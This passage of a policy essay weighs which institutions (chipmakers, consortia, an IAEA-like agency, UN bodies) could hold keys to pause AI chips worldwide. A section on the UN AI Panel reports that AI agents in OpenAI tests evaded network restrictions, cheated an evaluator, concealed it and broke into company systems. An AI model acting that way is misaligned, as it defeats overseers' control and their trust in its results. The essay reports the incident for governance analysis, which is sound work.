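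Nvidia has since changed its position somewhat, and now requires some foreign cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, a location tool that dates from late 2025. The tool estimates location from server data and signal travel times, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia announced the requirement on November 30, 2026, the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face Congress about smuggling.

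According to a congressman quoted in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026), Huang conceded under oath at those sessions that some Nvidia chips had reached China, after earlier denials. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export law. The committee's Republican majority said he did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company at the centre of the inquiry. If a chipmaker's head cannot account for a suspect customer's purchases, anyone checking that every chip is in the scheme should not rely on the chipmaker's sales records alone.

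### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make location checks compulsory. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee approved in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the commerce secretary would have to require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion. The mechanism could be hardware, firmware or software, but periodic audits at the buyer's site would also count, so the law might not require any change to the chips themselves. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, and that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. Inspections under Buterin's scheme would have the same weakness.

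Washington's most advanced chip-control bill does not include the one function that an authorization key needs, which is Foster's idea of chips that will not start without authorization. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the draft prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process and postponed throttling until after a feasibility study.

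The bill is not yet law. A House committee approved it on March 26 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026), a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to China. Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with two other export-control measures. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on December 3, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). As of December 5, Congress had not passed the package.

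Beijing had already denounced the three measures in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Act would help any later scheme by getting chipmakers used to building in controls at an outsider's request. But the request would come from the US Commerce Department, and after the H20 affair Chinese buyers are likely to assume that any new security circuit serves Washington, no matter whose public keys it contains.

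### Whose orders a company follows

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced AI models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the episode as part of a de facto licensing system, although the president's executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Anthropic held no signing key, but the government needed no new law to take its models off the market. A chipmaker whose exports depend on the same department is at least as exposed to such pressure.

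The US government might be able to use export law to stop an American key holder from publishing its weekly signature. Few presidents would want to, because under a 3-of-3 scheme this would halt chips everywhere, including in the United States. A president is more likely to order the company to sign during a pause, but export law can't compel a company to act, so the government would need another power. One candidate is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to put defence contracts first, though it is unclear whether a court would apply it to a signature.

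A government may be able to influence a chipmaker without a formal order. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang lost his post for 11 days in 2026 over misconduct, then returned with President Trump's backing, according to The Straits Times (*Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress*, 2026). Huang told senators that Trump called him twice during the absence and that Vice President Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). At the same hearing, Senator Scott told him that "Allegiance to this country is not negotiable" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). A senator may reasonably expect that of an American company, but a company holding keys for the whole world would have to be able to refuse. Huawei has the same problem with Beijing,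 since Chinese law obliges companies to assist state intelligence work.

### Could a chipmaker hold a key?

Large chip and cloud companies are the best at the technical work. They already run automated signing services on a scale that no international body has attempted, and they could probably handle even Petrie's two billion signatures a day. They also move quickly. Fleet Intelligence reached more than 100,000 chips about a year after it was announced, while the Chip Security Act has been in Congress since May 2025. O'Gara and colleagues give commercial reasons for chipmakers to cooperate. Better monitoring would help chipmakers enforce their terms of service, for example against customers who buy cheaper gaming cards to train AI, and might persuade governments to let them sell to more countries.

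Those are reasons for a chipmaker to install the authorization mechanism, but none of them would lead it to withhold a signature. A pause of one or two years would idle the chips it had just sold and destroy demand for the next generation. O'Gara and colleagues think government bodies are more likely to put safety first because they are less subject to commercial incentives. By that criterion, a chipmaker is about the worst candidate.

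Competition makes chipmakers even less suitable as key holders. Buterin's signature works on every chip, so a key held by Nvidia would let it switch off Google's and AMD's products, and they would be foolish to agree. If each company instead held a key only for its own chips, the first to refuse to sign would lose its customers to the others. Chipmakers are technically competent but not independent, and four of the five largest are not independent of one another because they answer to the same government. They are better suited to installing keys under inspection, and perhaps to running a vault under contract, than to deciding whether to sign.

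### Consortia

An industry consortium could spread control of the keys among competitors. The Trusted Computing Group, which AMD, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded in 2003, writes the specifications behind much of today's device security but does not hold the resulting keys. For example, NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a network processor whose certificates follow one of the group's drafts but, like Nvidia's other certificates, lead back to Nvidia. The group has spent two decades writing formats for rival companies, so it is well prepared to define the weekly message and the way chips check it, but this work has not prepared it to refuse to send a message.

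Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on the safety of advanced AI, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members would probably be the first to see early signs that a system was dangerous enough to justify a pause, so a key holder would want the Forum's evidence. But a pause would also affect these companies first, and all of them are American.

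Any consortium that decided when to pause would also face problems under competition law. When rival companies agree to restrict output, regulators tend to treat the agreement as a cartel, even if the companies have a good reason. The members would need an exemption, and the government that granted it could threaten to revoke it.

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust, a block of circuitry that chipmakers can build into their own products. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, where companies share designs for data-centre hardware. Like the Trusted Computing Group, Caliptra is not a key holder, since each chipmaker supplies its own keys. But it has more to offer, because its specification lets a chip require firmware signatures from both its owner and its maker, so the circuit already has the logic for requiring more than one party's consent.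 Its developers could extend that logic to check a weekly message against three outside public keys. Chinese and American engineers could then examine the same design, and inspectors could take a chip apart and compare it with the published version.

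## The IAEA's record and the proposal for an AI agency modelled on it

Chipmakers can install authorization keys, but someone who doesn't sell chips has to decide whether to sign. Among public bodies, writers on AI most often take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna as a model. Governments founded it in 1957 to spread civilian nuclear technology and to check that nobody uses that technology as cover for making weapons. It meets Buterin's requirement that at least one signer have no military affiliation, and it has spent decades reporting findings that governments did not welcome.

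### From an inspector's sample to the Security Council

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They also accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A state declares its material and facilities. Inspectors then weigh and sample the material, put seals on containers, and leave cameras running between visits. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024 and carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities.

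If inspectors find a discrepancy, they tell the agency's Director General, who asks the state to explain it and reports to the Board of Governors if the explanation is inadequate. The Board has 35 member states. The outgoing Board designates 13 of them, mainly countries with advanced nuclear industries, and the annual conference of all members elects the other 22 by region. In practice, the United States, Russia and China always have seats. A simple majority of those voting decides most questions, and no state has a veto.

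If the IAEA's Board finds a state in breach, it must report the breach to the UN Security Council and General Assembly, though it can delay doing so. The standard safeguards agreement also lets the Board report a state when the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone missing, so a state gains little by hiding the evidence. The Board can cut off the IAEA's technical help, and the annual conference can suspend a member's privileges if the Board recommends it and two-thirds of those voting agree. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions, and the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto them.

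IAEA inspectors aim to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material within a set time. A significant quantity is roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, allowing for waste. The time limit for each material is based on how long it would take to turn that material into a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
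| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium still in used fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The IAEA planned a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026, with no increase for inflation. The safeguards part is €146.0 million plus $26.5 million, or €172.4 million at the IAEA's accounting rate of one dollar to the euro. The safeguards department has roughly 900 staff, of whom perhaps 300 are inspectors. Members also pay late. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026) reports that they had not paid €124.2 million of their 2025 contributions, nearly a third of the total. Inspectors can postpone some trips when money is short, but an agency holding authorization keys would still have to sign every week.

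### When an agency controls the material

The IAEA inspects nuclear facilities and reports on them, but national regulators license reactors, which can keep running even when their government is in dispute with the agency. An authorization key would let its holder decide whether AI compute can run, a power the IAEA has never had over reactors. The closest comparisons are the 1946 Baruch Plan, which proposed international control of atomic energy, and the IAEA's bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan.

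In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US delegate to the UN's new atomic energy commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of the nuclear industry, from the mines onward, and license the rest. Baruch drew on an earlier report for the State Department, which questioned whether inspectors alone could keep up with national industries that had many opportunities to cheat. If the authority alone could legally enrich uranium, any other enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The report also suggested spreading the authority's plants among countries, so that no government could gain much by seizing the ones on its territory.

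Baruch added that no state should be able to veto punishment. The Soviet Union objected to that and to the timing, since the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. In December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not proceed without Soviet consent. Buterin's scheme would draw a similarly clear line, because an industrial AI chip without the checking circuit would be a violation whatever its owner was doing with it. It would also have a similar timing problem, because the United States would be asking China to accept the circuits while American firms still controlled most of the roots of trust.

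The IAEA does have a much smaller fuel bank in Kazakhstan, where it has owned about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium since 2019, roughly enough to fill one large reactor. Donors including the United States, the European Union and the investor Warren Buffett contributed about $150 million. A state may buy from the bank if a political dispute has cut off its normal supply and its safeguards record is clean. The Director General applies criteria that the Board set in advance, so a sale does not need another political vote. This arrangement is a useful model for a key holder, but no state is known to have asked for the uranium, so nobody has seen the agency refuse a request.

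### Iraq and North Korea

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear site at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found all the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on enrichment in undeclared buildings, some on the same site. The agency didn't know about this work, so its report that no declared fuel had been diverted was accurate but gave a badly misleading picture of Iraq's nuclear activities. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the inspected fuel and make a bomb before anyone could react, but the Gulf War interrupted it.

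Inspectors discovered the wider programme only after Iraq's defeat, when the Security Council gave them the right to go almost anywhere. The Board found Iraq in breach in July 1991, about two months after those inspections began. States responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places. Inspectors of AI chips could repeat the IAEA's mistake of the 1980s if they visited only registered data centres.

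North Korea was a better test of the agency's science. In May 1992 the country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so chemists can estimate from a sample when the plutonium was separated. The IAEA's samples pointed to three separations in different years. In February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the NPT. On April 1, 11 months after the false declaration, the Board reported the country to the Security Council. The Council only urged North Korea to comply, and the United States negotiated a freeze of the plutonium programme in 1994.

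The freeze collapsed in late 2002 after Washington accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. That December, North Korea broke the agency's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled its inspectors. About seven weeks later, on February 12, 2003, the Board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council. The Council imposed no sanctions before North Korea fired a series of missiles in July 2006, and North Korea tested a nuclear device that October. The IAEA had been right, and the second time it had also been quick, but states did very little in response to its warning.

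The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 despite the IAEA's findings. Inspectors had returned in November 2002, and the following March the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. He also said that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger, which the agency had received only about a month earlier, were forgeries. The invasion began less than two weeks after he spoke, and American investigators later confirmed that Iraq had not restarted its programme. The United States opposed ElBaradei's reappointment in 2005 but gave way after finding too little support.

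### Iran since June 2025

The latest Iranian case began with uranium particles that inspectors had found at places Iran had never declared. In May 2025 the current Director General, Rafael Grossi, linked three of these sites to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. On June 12 the Board found Iran in breach for its failures to cooperate since 2019, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It postponed any decision on when to report Iran to the Security Council. The vote was 19 to three, with 11 abstentions, and China and Russia were among the three opposed, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025).

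Iran called the resolution political and announced a new enrichment facility the same day, according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025). Inspectors planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 13, but Israel began bombing that day. As of November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

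The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gives a timeline of what followed. The United States attacked three nuclear sites on June 22, and by the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. On July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo in September on how inspections could resume, but Iran cancelled that agreement on November 20, the day the Board passed another resolution. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) treats the cancellation as a response to the vote. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped until a visit to the Bushehr nuclear power station in June.

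When the first bombing began, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, containing about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, but by December 2026 it had been unable to check any of this stock for almost 18 months. In February it had told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular traffic near tunnels where Iran had kept some of the material, and asked to inspect the tunnels. Iran replied that they had been the target of illegal attacks, and did not let the inspectors in.

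The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on September 9, 2026, 15 months after finding it in breach. The vote was 23 to three, with eight abstentions and one member unable to vote because it had not paid its dues (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*). A similar report in 2006 led to several rounds of sanctions. This time China and Russia joined Iran in condemning the resolution, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Council discussed the matter in October, but diplomats expected little because China and Russia could veto any action, and Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described the referral as largely symbolic. In November Grossi told the Board that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the past quarter (Murphy, 2026, *West presses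 Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

### Iran's charge of partisanship

Iran blames the agency as well as its attackers. It cited the IAEA's failure to condemn the strikes as a reason for suspending cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, argued that holding Iran responsible for the loss of monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). In November a foreign ministry spokesman complained of "one-sided and biased reporting" influenced by the US and Europe, according to Al Jazeera's *Rafael Grossi is eyeing the UN’s top job* (2026).

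The agency replies that it applies one rule to everybody. On the first day of the bombing, Grossi told the Board that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, and he cited resolutions that call such attacks violations of international law. In June 2026 he said there were no "double or triple standards" and that an attack on any facility was unacceptable (IAEA, 2026). *Von Wien nach New York?* (Steiner, 2026) quotes him as saying that he wants to check facts and not take sides, and that if he points a finger at someone, there may be no second conversation.

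Iran's complaint is weak against the inspectors but stronger against the Board. The particles found at undeclared sites predate the bombing, and Iran never explained them convincingly. But the United States bombed Iranian facilities under safeguards and then co-sponsored the resolution that reported Iran for withholding access. The Board's 35 members are governments pursuing their own interests, however careful the laboratory work is. A compute key holder with a similar board should expect the same accusation the first time it withholds a signature, and should publish its technical findings before the board votes on them.

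Grossi has made the agency's position harder by running for UN secretary-general while still in office. Al Jazeera cites a report that China had ruled him out as too close to Washington. In the straw poll of November 30, 2026, he received seven votes of encouragement and eight of discouragement, including three from permanent members, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). His candidacy is a problem even if he is honest, because the five governments that can veto his promotion include the one that bombed Iran and two that defend it. The head of a key holder should be barred from seeking such a post until some years after leaving.

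### The removal of José Bustani

Unlike ElBaradei, José Bustani lost his post after displeasing the United States. Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical sites much as the IAEA inspects nuclear ones. Members had reappointed him unanimously in 2000 for a term lasting until 2005. Early in 2002 the United States began a campaign to remove him, accusing him of mismanagement. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have sent his inspectors to Baghdad and weakened the case for war.

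A motion of no confidence failed in the OPCW's executive council that March. The United States, which paid more than a fifth of the budget, then obtained a special conference of all the members. On April 22, 48 of the 145 members voted to dismiss him, seven voted against and 43 abstained, so the votes of a third of the members were enough. In July 2003, almost four months after the invasion of Iraq, the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies, ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages. He did not return to the post.

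Whatever the truth about his management, the case shows that a fixed term does little to protect an agency's head when a major funder wants him gone and most members would rather not get involved. The campaign to remove him took only a few months. A compute pause would last one or two years, long enough for several such campaigns, and would hurt governments' interests far more than an invitation to Iraq did.

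### Proposals for an AI agency

Academics, companies and political leaders began calling for "an IAEA for AI" in mid-2023, and another call for a new international body followed in September 2026. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out one of the fuller proposals. Its International AI Agency would set safety standards for the most advanced AI, monitor and inspect the companies and data centres involved, and spread access to the benefits. The agency would develop in stages from cooperation between national AI safety institutes, with data centre inspections coming last. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would be the equivalent of the NPT. States without certified regulation could not import the best chips, which would give them a practical reason to join.

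Belfield answers the objections that governments disagree about the danger, that software is too intangible to inspect, and that the IAEA itself has failed. He expects tests of new models to settle much of the disagreement. On inspection, he makes the usual case for compute governance, pointing out that many steps in the AI supply chain involve one to three companies, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each controlled nuclear item. He defends the IAEA by saying that most assessments find it remarkably successful. This defence was reasonable in September 2024. The loss of Iran's uranium stock has made it harder to sustain, although the inspectors did not choose to leave the stock behind.

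Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a lighter model in 2023. Their International AI Organization would certify that a country regulates its AI companies properly, while national regulators would oversee the companies. Other states would restrict trade with uncertified countries. Belfield notes that this model differs only in degree from the agency he proposes. Certification needs fewer inspectors and intrudes less on sovereignty, but it relies on each government to report honestly on its most valuable companies. Governments would also have to keep enforcing trade restrictions against countries they might want as allies.

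Neither body would switch anything off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft treaty that comes closer. MIRI is a US non-profit that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk. Under the treaty, the United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. By Belfield's figures, that limit is a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. Training with between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need approval and monitoring.

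The draft also sets something like a significant quantity for AI, since nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. An H100 can do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so at half that speed 16 of them would take about four years to reach the banned level. A hidden cluster of 1,600 would take about two weeks, so inspectors would have to find it in less time than the IAEA allows itself to detect missing highly enriched uranium.

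Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly, and they acknowledge that its membership reflects who has power. This is reasonable because a pause is hardly possible without both countries. But as a key holder, the council would be two governments with large militaries and nobody to break a tie. If signing required both to agree, either could halt the world's AI chips by refusing. If withholding the signature required both to agree, either could block a pause, and the one ahead in AI would be tempted to do so.

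### Grossi's view of AI control

Grossi, the head of the IAEA, does not seem to want a similar agency for AI. In July 2026, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti published an interview with him titled *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* ("Grossi opposed global control over artificial intelligence"). His quoted words are a little milder than the headline. He said he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance, because algorithms are so complex that it is almost impossible to take in what is happening in Russia, China and the United States. He asked how anyone could put all that in one bag and pretend to manage it. He preferred a practical approach with some common criteria, and said it was very important to get minimum guarantees from the leading companies, much as the IAEA works with Russia's nuclear company, Rosatom.

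Complexity is a good argument against licensing individual algorithms, but a weaker one against a common signature for chips, which works without anyone understanding what the chips compute. The key holder still has to judge whether AI has become dangerous enough to justify a pause, though, and Grossi's doubt is fair here. Inspectors have had decades to learn how to measure plutonium, which behaves the same way in every country, while an AI agency would be judging systems that change every few months, with tests that its own experts might dispute.

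### Could such an agency hold a key?

The record of the IAEA's technical staff is the best argument for an agency of this kind. They contradicted North Korea in 1993 and the United States in 2003, and were right both times. They also have long experience with seals, cameras and guarded records, which is close to what custody of a key requires. The agency can report a state because it cannot verify compliance, without first proving a violation, and this power would be just as valuable for AI. If a government shut inspectors out of its largest data centres, a key holder with that power could treat the lost access as grounds for a pause.

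Some of the IAEA's worst failures would matter less to a key holder. The IAEA needs the Security Council to turn a finding into a penalty, and a state's permission to enter a building. A key holder could start a pause without either, because the chips stop when they don't receive the signature. It would still need inspectors to find chips outside the scheme, and a state that barred inspectors could secretly try to remove the circuits that check for the signature. The NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons and does not require them to accept the same safeguards as other members. Buterin's common signature would allow no such exemption, which is fairer but gives the most powerful states less reason to join.

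The Board's voting rules would need the most change. Reactors keep running when the Board cannot agree on a nuclear case, but a deadlock would stop the chips if a compute agency needed a new majority for every signature. Signing each week unless the board votes to withhold would be safer, but the majority required to withhold would then determine whether a pause is possible. Both votes on Iran would have passed with a simple majority of those voting. Two-thirds of all 35 members is 24 votes, and even the September 2026 referral got only 23.

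Slowness is another weakness. The Board acted within weeks when North Korea openly broke the seals, but it took months or years when a state was hiding something, and a dangerous training run may be over in a few months. Criteria agreed in advance, like those for the fuel bank, would save time. The IAEA's record also doesn't show how its members would behave if it had real power to stop something they valued. Members have mostly been able to ignore its findings, and even then some tried to get rid of the people who delivered them.

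Giving a key to the IAEA itself would be difficult. Its statute covers atomic energy, so members would almost certainly have to amend it, and two-thirds of them would have to ratify the change. In 1999 they approved an amendment to enlarge the Board from 35 seats to 43, and 25 years later it had still not come into force. Adding control over the world's AI chips would be a much bigger change, so governments that wanted an agency with that power would probably do better to found a new one.

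## The United Nations and its new AI bodies

Governments that wanted a new institution to hold a key would probably think first of the United Nations, which already has two bodies devoted to AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual conference, but neither can give orders. The General Assembly, in which each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote, created both by consensus on August 26, 2025.

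### The Scientific Panel

The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the Panel 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General, who heads the UN's staff, recommends candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The Panel reviews existing research and publishes one report a year, plus shorter briefs. The resolution requires the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel may describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it.

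Secretary-General António Guterres chose the Panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Philippine newspaper the Inquirer. The United States insisted on a recorded vote. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine abstained because it believed the Russian nominee had ties to a state-owned bank.

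The Panel does well on geographic balance. It includes two Americans, two Chinese, a Russian, an Iranian and an Israeli. Each member has promised not to take instructions from any government, and the UN does not review or approve the Panel's findings.

Its finances are much weaker. The resolution told the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources" and invited donations. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for support it could not have worked without. The report lists 21 people in the secretariat, nine of them rapporteurs from other UN agencies and departments. A body that publishes once a year can operate this way, but a key holder would have to keep working every week, even when a donation is late.

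### What the Panel has produced

Guterres launched the preliminary report on July 1, 2026, with the Panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). The Panel found no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. It also described an "evidence dilemma," in which it may be too late to act on a danger by the time governments have good evidence of it. A key holder that waited for proof before withholding its signature would have the same problem.

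On September 21 the Panel published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on an incident at OpenAI. Between May and July, AI agents in the company's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that should have stayed separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Panel concluded that stopping these agents did not show that people could control more capable ones. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was, and it made no recommendations.

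The Panel drew on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by the non-profit evaluator METR, and wider research. It has no inspectors, so a key holder that relied on it would learn about a danger only after a company chose to disclose it. An institution that signed authorizations weekly would have made at least seven decisions between the end of the incident and the brief's publication.

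Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel misread the case. They contend that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, that the failure was one of security and oversight, and that the obvious remedy is to make the company liable. The Panel partly agrees in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which gives overlooked cybersecurity basics as the default interpretation. But the Panel also says that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions.

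It makes sense for a key holder to halt everyone's chips after an incident only if the fault lies in methods that all the leading companies use. If one company was careless, a regulator can punish that company instead. Experts may still disagree about the cause long after the incident, so a rule that required agreement on it would probably never lead to a pause.

### The Global Dialogue

The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year and produces a summary by its co-chairs. The first session took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, with more than 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent a White House adviser.

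Before the session, the organizers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found that delegations said very little in their statements about which forum should keep AI from endangering peace. The theme most likely to produce commitments was universal access to AI. Most UN members want more computing power, and under a pause they would have to accept less before many of them have had much.

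Both bodies could also disappear. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize noted that the Dialogue is currently mandated to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. The Assembly may decide both bodies' future at its session beginning in September 2027, years before chips with a built-in checking circuit could be common.

### What a UN key holder would need

The Panel wrote in its preliminary report that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States", so the Assembly could try to give it a key. To do so, it would have to rewrite most of the founding resolution to let the Panel make decisions, give it permanent staff and remove its expiry date. The Assembly would also have to drop the clause limiting both bodies to non-military AI, because Buterin's common signature stops military chips along with all the others.

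The Panel would be better left as it is. Its co-chairs avoided policy recommendations because they thought these would politicize its evidence, and the power to stop the world's AI chips would politicize it far more. The Assembly can create subsidiary bodies under the UN Charter, so it could set up a separate signing office and require it to consider the Panel's findings. The Assembly would have to specify in its resolution who decides, on what criteria, and what happens if they cannot agree. It could not order Nvidia or Huawei to put the office's public key in their chips. That would take a treaty or national laws, above all in the United States and China.

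The office itself need not be expensive. If it had 80 staff, including seven card holders at each of two vaults, at an average cost of $250,000 per person per year, staffing would cost $20 million a year. Equipment, security and audits might add another $10 million. The total of $30 million would be under 1% of the UN's regular budget for 2026, about $3.45 billion.

The difficulty is getting the money on time. The United States is supposed to pay 22% of the regular budget and China about 20%. In January 2026 Guterres warned members that late payments could leave the UN without cash by July. The office should therefore have three years' costs, about $90 million on these assumptions, in a separate fund before any chip depends on its key.

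### Through the Security Council

If the office existed and the Panel reported that AI agents had escaped their developer's control and were still spreading, the resolution could let the Security Council decide whether to withhold the next signature. The Council has 15 members, and a substantive decision needs nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members. It can meet within hours. If it finds a threat to peace, its orders bind every state, so it could start a pause and require governments to punish anyone who evaded the pause.

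As with a council of two governments, the effect of a veto would depend on the default. Any of the five permanent members could block a pause if the office signs unless told to stop, or halt the world's chips indefinitely if it signs only with the Council's approval. The UN embargo on Iraq worked similarly. It began in 1990 with no end date, the United States and Britain could veto its removal, and most of it lasted nearly 13 years.

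The Security Council once designed a way around the veto. In 2015 it agreed to lift sanctions on Iran under a nuclear deal. If any government in the deal complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them off, so a veto could only help bring them back. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month over the objections of China and Russia.

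A compute pause could work in the same way. The signing office would stop signing when fixed criteria were met, and start again if the Council voted for it or when the pause reached a time limit, perhaps two years. But the five permanent members would have to give up their vetoes in advance. In 2015 they did that for one country and for ten years, a much smaller concession than giving up a veto over their own AI industries.

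On September 23, 2026, two days after the Panel's brief, the Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France called the meeting as that month's president. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the meeting that talks among governments must not "drift toward global governance". China took the opposite position. The meeting was only a briefing, so there was nothing yet for the United States to veto.

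The Security Council would also be a poor choice for the key holder that Buterin wants to be free of military ties, because all five permanent members have nuclear weapons and the Council can authorize wars.

### Through the General Assembly

No country has a veto in the Assembly. Under the Charter, important questions, including recommendations on peace and security, require two-thirds of the votes cast for or against. A decision on a pause would presumably count as one. If all 193 members voted for or against, a pause would need 129 votes. The Panel's members received 117, and approving them was much less painful for governments than a pause would be. But many governments prefer to abstain or stay away from awkward votes, which lowers the number needed; in the Panel vote, two-thirds was only 80.

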